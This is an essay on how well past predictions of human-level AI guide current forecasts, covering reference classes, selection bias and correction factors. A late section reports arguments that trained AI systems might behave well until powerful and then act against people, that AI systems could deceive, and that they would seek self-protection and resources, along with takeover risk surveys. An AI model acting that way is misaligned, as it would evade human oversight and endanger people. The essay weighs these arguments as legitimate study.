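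The usual remedy is to start from a **reference class**, a set of past cases used to judge a new one. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the method, which Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed in 2003. A planner collects similar projects, works out how their results were distributed, and compares the new project with them. Suppose 80 of 100 road tunnels cost no more than 1.4 times their original estimates. A city that wants an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget on its next tunnel should multiply the engineers' estimate by 1.4.

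Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends the same approach in his essay *Planning Fallacy*. He tells planners to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore whatever seems special about their own. He writes that the answer will sound "hideously long" and will be true. But he recommends this only for projects that broadly resemble earlier ones.

AI research does not fit this pattern very well, because nobody in 1957 knew how to build a chess champion in the way the students knew how to write a thesis. The students overran by a factor of 1.6, but Simon's chess prediction was wrong by a factor of 4, so the planning fallacy probably explains only part of his error. The planning fallacy is also a better reason to distrust a company's promises about its own products than to distrust an outsider's forecast.

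### Which forecasts people remember

Whether past estimates were too low depends on whose estimates we count. Suppose we ask 90 researchers how long a problem will take to solve. Thirty answer 20 years, thirty answer 60 and thirty answer 180, and the problem takes 60 years. The median answer was right. But if newspapers interview only the thirty most optimistic researchers, readers will conclude that the field underestimated the problem by a factor of three.

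There is some evidence of this kind of selection. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements about human-level AI with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest roughly matched them. Overall, the survey dates were around a decade later. We would expect this if people with surprising views are keener to publish them.

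The 1972 survey reported by Donald Michie is especially useful here because it asked ordinary researchers. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the survey's 63 respondents greatly outnumber the eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the same collection. Their median estimate was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years in almost all later surveys.

There are also fewer independent cases than predictions, because the predictions are about a single event, the arrival of human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018, and lists 19 surveys since 1972. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, everyone who said 2000 will have been wrong about the same thing, so counting them separately adds little evidence.

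Forecasters also influence one another. Of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser examined, 18 came from a fairly close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011–2012. The people who collected the forecasts had links to both sources, so they may have missed forecasts from other circles. Muehlhauser therefore cautions against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the data.

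Separate problems with separate outcomes, such as chess, translation and Go, are better evidence, but there are far fewer of them. Some forecasts about these problems were also too pessimistic.

The field also partly corrected itself. AI Impacts found that six very early predictions all gave a shorter wait than the median of 30 years in its collection. The chance of this happening by luck is 1.6 per cent, the same as six heads in a row. By 1972 the typical researcher was much more cautious than Simon had been.

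Even the 1972 median estimate of fifty years was too short, but the error may turn out to be small. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, the estimate will have been off by a factor of 1.2, and if it arrives in 2072, by a factor of 2. The survey seems to have offered only five options, so some people who chose fifty years may have had a shorter wait in mind. The first premise is therefore true of the typical researcher as well as the famous optimists, but the typical researcher's error was probably much smaller.

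### Always twenty years away

According to a common joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this on 95 predictions, reducing each to a single date. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

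They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model. As a result, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public. Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the comparison in their 2014 study of famous predictions.

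Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Futurists | 47 per cent | 20 per cent |
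| Others | 13 per cent | 50 per cent |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. People who worked on general intelligence were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work.

The resemblance between failed predictions and more recent ones is also weaker evidence than it seems. A 1970 prediction that AI would take sixty years could not have been proved wrong by 2012, so the failed predictions from that period exclude forecasts of such long waits.

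AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times. This supports the joke, but it doesn't mean that today's forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose people always predict human-level AI in 30 years, and it arrives in 2040. A forecast made in 1980 would be 30 years too early, one made in 2010 would be exactly right, and one made in 2030 would be 20 years too late. We can't tell whether today's forecasts are too early or too late without knowing when human-level AI will arrive.

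### Whether today's forecasts resemble the old ones

Armstrong and Sotala also asked whether anyone could be good at this kind of forecasting. Research on expert judgement suggests that experts do best when a task is repeated, can be divided into parts, and gives quick feedback on mistakes. Predicting the first human-level AI has almost none of these features, and this has not changed since 1957.

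However, forecasters now get much more feedback on intermediate steps. Every year they can compare their predictions of test scores, revenue and spending with the results, whereas Simon had only a few successful programs to go on. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Still, a trend in test scores may not lead to human-level AI, and McDermott's warning about names applies to tests as well as programs.

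Opinions also change quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take another decade to make AI agents work. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he tried new coding agents two months later and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes an earlier swing, in which excitement rose after the AI 2027 scenario came out but later faded. Such swings are a reason to give wide ranges, but they don't show whether forecasts will turn out too early or too late.

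People who discount AI forecasts because of past hype can make the opposite mistake and underestimate AI. The former journalist Dylan Matthews criticised the effective altruism movement in 2015 for worrying about a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says he was obviously wrong. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream scientists and financial institutions would be preparing for it. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast that AI infrastructure investment would reach $520 billion in 2026; actual investment was on course for $650–700 billion.

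But Matthews may be selecting his examples too. People who took AI seriously in 2015 and turned out to be right are easier to remember than those who made bold predictions about other technologies. He acknowledges this problem and cites the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong.

### What caused the errors

If early researchers were wrong mainly because their computers were too weak, their errors are a weaker guide to future difficulty as computers improve. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the four organisers of the Dartmouth project, designed the IBM 701, which had about 9 kilobytes of memory. Armstrong and colleagues observe that anyone who expected such machines to be intelligent was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

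Suppose a champion chess program needed a computer a million times faster than those of 1957. If speeds doubled every two years, such a computer would take 40 years to arrive, because twenty doublings multiply the speed by just over a million. Simon could then have been right about the method and wrong only about the hardware. The numbers are illustrative, but the explanation is consistent with Moravec's and Sutton's arguments and with the late success of neural networks.

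It fits household robots less well, because they still struggle even though computers have passed the speed Moravec thought robots would need. Growth in computing power can also slow if companies run short of money or electricity.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight from "grind", which is steady work with enough money and people. Insight is harder to predict. Managers can often estimate grind quite well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859. McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

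A missing idea may be found earlier or later than expected, and the effect on a forecast depends on how many ideas the project needs. Suppose there are three ideas, and each independently has an even chance of being found by the target date. The project has a one in eight chance of finishing on time if it needs all three, and a seven in eight chance if any one is enough. Founders who thought AI needed only one or two new ideas would therefore have been too optimistic if it needed ten, and researchers today could be making the same mistake. But if any one of several ideas would solve a problem, it may be easier than it looks.

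Incentives to overpromise remain too, since companies still need investors and researchers still need grants. But incentives can also make researchers play down what is coming. In June 1972, ten prominent men from AI research and related industries, including Michie, met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence. They said it was too early to speculate about its effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this claim was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding.

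The old errors are therefore a poor guide to problems that mainly need faster computers, but a better guide when the necessary ideas are still missing or the forecaster has something to sell. Human-level AI could require both faster computers and new ideas.

### Correcting a forecast

We can test the inference by using past errors to correct a current forecast. In the AI Digest survey of late 2024 and early 2025, half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, five years from the start of 2025. Simon expected a chess champion in 10 years and it took 40. Multiplying the five years by 4 to correct for the same error gives 2045. But Rémi Coulom guessed in 2014 that Go would take about ten years, and it took about two. Multiplying by 0.2 instead gives the start of 2026.

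Other cases from the record give other dates.

| Past case | Expected | Actual | Factor | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation (Dostert, 1954) | 5 years | About 57 years | 11 | About 2080 |
| Chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 10 years | 40 years | 4 | 2045 |
| Students' theses (1994) | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 1.6 | 2033 |
| AI 2027's forecasts for 2025 | Full speed | 65 per cent of that speed | 1.5 | Late 2032 |
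| Mathematical Olympiad gold (median AI expert, 2022) | 8 years | 3 years | 0.4 | Late 2026 |
| Beating a top Go player (Coulom, 2014) | 10 years | 2 years | 0.2 | Start of 2026 |

The corrected dates span more than half a century. The Go date has already passed, and machines can't yet outperform people at every task, so Go was a poor guide to this forecast, though somebody making the correction in early 2025 would not have known that.

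Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average of 4 and 0.2 is 2.1, which moves the date to 2035. The geometric average, which treats being four times too slow and four times too fast as equal errors, is about 0.9, which moves it to 2029.

The reference class should therefore match the forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving trucks by 2027. Language models could write fluent essays by the end of 2022, while driverless vehicles still worked only in limited conditions in 2026, so no single correction could have fixed both forecasts.

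A forecast that machines will outperform people at *every* task has not come true if they do so at only 99 tasks out of 100. This requirement, rather than Simon's mistake about chess, is a good reason to expect a date later than 2030. A forecast of next year's mathematics scores would need a different correction, probably in the opposite direction.

### Whether making AI safe will also prove harder

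Researchers have long disagreed about whether people could stay in control of intelligent machines. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered a question on this in 1972 thought the risk of an eventual "takeover" by machines was negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI companies greatly underestimate how hard it will be to make superhuman AI safe. Companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so engineers cannot simply choose a system's goals. Training rewards good behaviour, but a system could behave well for many reasons, some of which might lead it to act against people once it had enough power.

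Overconfident engineers usually learn from their failures. In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky described young researchers who start out hopeful and become cynical veterans after they learn how hard their problem is. He and Soares think the most important lesson about superhuman AI would come too late, because nobody would survive to use it. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair once it is out of reach. They also compare current AI safety work to alchemy, as Dreyfus did with AI research itself in 1965.

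This argument draws on the same history as the difficulty claim, but it doesn't require AI to arrive late. If capable AI comes early and safety is hard, people will have less time to prepare. If building capable AI and making it safe both prove harder than expected, safety researchers may get some of the extra time they need, so a long record of delays in building AI could be mildly good news for safety.

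In a 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished having to get the last step right from being unable to learn anything beforehand. Researchers can study deception and other failures in weaker systems, where mistakes are survivable. The dispute is largely about whether those failures are similar enough to the ones that would matter later. A space probe can pass every ground test and still fail in space, but the tests catch many faults.

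Some safety problems may also have proved easier than expected. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4's ability to judge whether an outcome was good was evidence against earlier worries about explaining human values to a machine. People on Yudkowsky and Soares's side replied that they had expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett's evidence bears much more on whether an AI can understand human values than on whether it can be made to care about them.

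Choosing a reference class is as difficult here as it was for forecasting. Engineers made flying very safe, but they learned a great deal from crashes, so aviation is encouraging only if AI failures also leave people able to learn. Past optimism about AI supports the claim that safety could be much harder than companies expect, but it can't establish that their methods will fail. Armstrong and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they assessed Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems with many different goals would all try to protect themselves and acquire resources. They judged it much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

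Even if the record of past overconfidence is too weak to support a precise forecast, it may still justify expensive precautions. Engineers who overestimate how hard safety is waste time and money, but underestimating it could be fatal if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

### Why "harder than expected" does not mean "impossible"

The corrections above cannot support the view that human-level AI will never exist, although some people take the record of missed deadlines as evidence for it. Multiplying five years by 4, 11 or any other finite factor only gives a later date. We can calculate a factor of 4 for chess only because somebody eventually built the chess champion.

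Unfinished projects have no such factor. Some of them may never succeed, but past failures alone don't show which ones. By 1880, mathematicians had failed for centuries to solve two famous problems. One was to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. The other was to prove Fermat's last theorem, that no three positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

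Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that squaring the circle with compass and straightedge is impossible. Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it. Lindemann's proof settled the question about the circle, which the long history of failed attempts had not done. Nobody has produced a comparable proof about human-level AI.
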